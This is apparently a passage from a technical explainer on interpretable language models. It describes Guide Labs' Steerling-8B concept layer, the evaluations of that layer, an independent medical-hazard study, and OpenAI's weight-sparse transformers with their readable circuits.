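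Rudin favoured image networks called prototype networks, which match a picture to training examples by comparing activations, not the pictures themselves. A person can therefore see that such a network matched a patch to a bird's head, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the shape or the sharpness of the image.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

A language model needs concepts for almost anything people write about. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and code, into 44 million short passages. It had another language model describe each passage with a few tags, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and a language model named each group.

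After discarding incoherent groups and merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had a library of 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups, which it had listed separately. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

### Splitting an output score

Steerling-8B writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model repeatedly fills in the position where it is most confident. At each position, the main layers produce a list of activations, h. As in most language models, the score of a possible token y is the dot product of h with a list of weights for that token, W_y. The concept layer sits just before this step and splits h into three parts:

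h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = Σ k_i K_i

û = Σ u_j U_j

Here k_i says how strongly named concept i is present, from 0 to 1, and K_i is a direction that the model learns for it. The second part does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The last part, ε, is whatever remains. The score then splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

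Suppose the model is completing "The bank refused the …" and has only two activations, h = (3, 2). If the weights for "loan" are (2, 1), the word's score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

| Part | Strength × direction | Result | Contribution to "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "consumer credit" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Named concept "banking regulation" | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
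| An unnamed concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Remainder | | (0.4, 0.7) | 1.5 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

Setting only "consumer credit" to zero lowers the score for "loan" to 4.4, exactly as predicted from the table. Whether the model still chooses "loan" depends on the scores of other words, because a concept that added 3.6 to every word's score would not affect the choice.

The split is exact only because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to 8 even if the named concepts were nonsense. Guide Labs acknowledges that a large remainder would make the split practically meaningless, so it trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss. It also randomly drops the remainder during training so that the model does not come to depend on it.

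In the base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6 per cent of the output scores on average, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example, this figure would be 81 per cent, although the named concepts contribute only 51 per cent.

### Tracing an output to words and documents

Steerling-8B also comes with tools for tracing an output to the user's words and to training texts. To trace an output to the user's words, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients with a blank token as the baseline. A blank token is a better baseline than the black image used for image classifiers, because the model learned in training to treat a blank as missing information. However, the method averages gradients over mixtures of a blank and a real word, which the model never saw in training. Replacing the word with a blank and running the model again would avoid this problem.

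Software searches the 11 billion training passages for those most similar to the output. Guide Labs notes that similarity does not show influence, and says that influence functions would take too much computation at this scale. The search might find an article about refused loans even if other texts taught the model to write the output, so the results are only leads to check.

### What the concepts cost

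Guide Labs measured how much the concept layer hurts performance by training small models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. Some models filled in blanks, like Steerling-8B, and others predicted the next token, like most language models. The loss in performance did not grow with scale for either type. Models with the layer even improved slightly faster, though partly because they started out worse. In the smallest models, the layer made up about 89 per cent of the weights.

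Larger training runs also produced models that recognised the labelled concepts more accurately and left less to the remainder. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer makes up only 4 per cent of the weights.

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The table shows average scores, out of 100, on its two sets of tests:

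| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (seven tests) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| After training to follow instructions (six tests) | 33.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The base model comes within about 10 per cent of the others' average, as Guide Labs says, but the instruction-following version is 26 per cent below it. The concept layer may not be the main reason. The training data contained little mathematics and code, and late in the main training run Guide Labs blanked out so many words that the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter. Later training recovered much of this loss. The other models also differ in data and design, so the comparison cannot show how much the concept layer itself affects performance.

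### Whether people recognised the concepts

A language model had named the concepts, and it could have given a convincing name to a meaningless group of tags. To check for this, Guide Labs showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in the passages labelled with a concept, without telling them the concept's name. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, a borderline case in 27 per cent and no recognisable concept in 17 per cent.

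In a second test, eight people who didn't know where the names came from rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

These results support the library, which Guide Labs built before the model, but they do not show that the model uses a concept as its name suggests. To test that, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words its direction favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

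### Whether editing a concept worked

Guide Labs tested whether strengthening a concept made the model write about it. For 72 random concepts, a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. At the end of the main training run, the text averaged 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, but about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead gave averages of 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

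Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such edits, which raised the averages to 1.25 and 1.06. This makes the concepts more useful as controls, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how the model normally works, because the model had been trained to produce the expected words.

Suppressing a concept is harder than the example with "loan" suggests. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, so Guide Labs subtracts a concept's contribution only from the words that the concept makes more likely. Its full method also changes activations in earlier layers, and the exact split does not predict the result of those changes.

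Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested edits independently on a medical task. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of the hazards. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard, and compared the results with changes to random concepts. In the cases written by a doctor, setting the concepts to zero had these effects:

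| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards now detected | Detected hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The difference between the two kinds of edit was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues suggest that the concept layer contributed too little to matter, because 99.92 per cent of the concept strengths were below 0.01. They conclude that being able to read a model's concepts does not mean being able to correct its errors.

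This is a fair warning, but the test provides little evidence about Steerling-8B in particular, because the model could hardly do the task. It flagged 35 per cent of the hazards and 30 per cent of the harmless cases. A model that flagged 36 per cent of cases at random would, on a second run, detect about 36 per cent of the hazards it had missed and miss about 64 per cent of those it had detected. The results for random concepts are close to these figures. The test also changed only the concept layer, while Guide Labs changes earlier layers as well.

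### What stays hidden

The split explains only the last step of the computation. The layers that determine which concepts are active contain most of the model's weights and are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. If the concept "lack of experience" contributed to a job applicant's rejection, the split would not show whether the model had inferred it from the résumé or from the applicant's name. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

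The unnamed concepts are another gap, because people have to interpret them after training, as with a sparse autoencoder's latents. People can study a concept by looking at the words it makes more likely.

A named concept may also carry information beyond its label, which is called leakage. To limit this, Guide Labs at first often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels, which left no room for hidden information. It later phased this out because no labels are available when people use the model. It also trained the named and unnamed concepts to carry different information. Its measure of their overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, but rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions.

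These measures would not reveal a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To find one, a researcher could take passages that are equally about sports and check whether the concept's strength predicts the gender of the people in them.

### Whether it inherits less bias

Neither Guide Labs' technical report nor the study by Basu and colleagues shows that Steerling-8B inherits less bias than an ordinary model. Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on 200 cases with the patient described as White, Black or Hispanic. It detected 45, 48 and 37 per cent of the hazards respectively, and the differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. The study did not repeat the comparison on an ordinary model.

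The design alone gives little reason to expect less bias. Steerling-8B learns to predict the same kind of text as other language models, and labelling that text with concepts does not remove any prejudice in it. The concepts could still make some bias easier to notice. If a demographic concept contributed strongly to the word "reject", an auditor would see an influence that a chain of thought might omit. But the influence could pass through an unnamed concept, or through one with a harmless-sounding name such as "lack of experience".

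A fair test would be to train two models on the same text, one with the concept layer and one without, and give both the paired résumés that Karvonen and Marks used. Researchers could then suppress the demographic concepts and see whether any gap closed.

### Networks with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the hidden layers themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had few enough connections for a person to follow.

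The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it while everything else was held at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network running, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

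The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and confirmed that the model then closed nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to predict an error and its cause, which the split in Steerling-8B does not allow.

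The method requires far more resources than a concept layer. These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Gao's team examined only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

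Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with added layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest training a sparse network in this way alongside a large model, using only a narrow set of texts, such as those in which the model refuses a request or deceives someone. Explaining one kind of behaviour would take much less computation than explaining the whole model.
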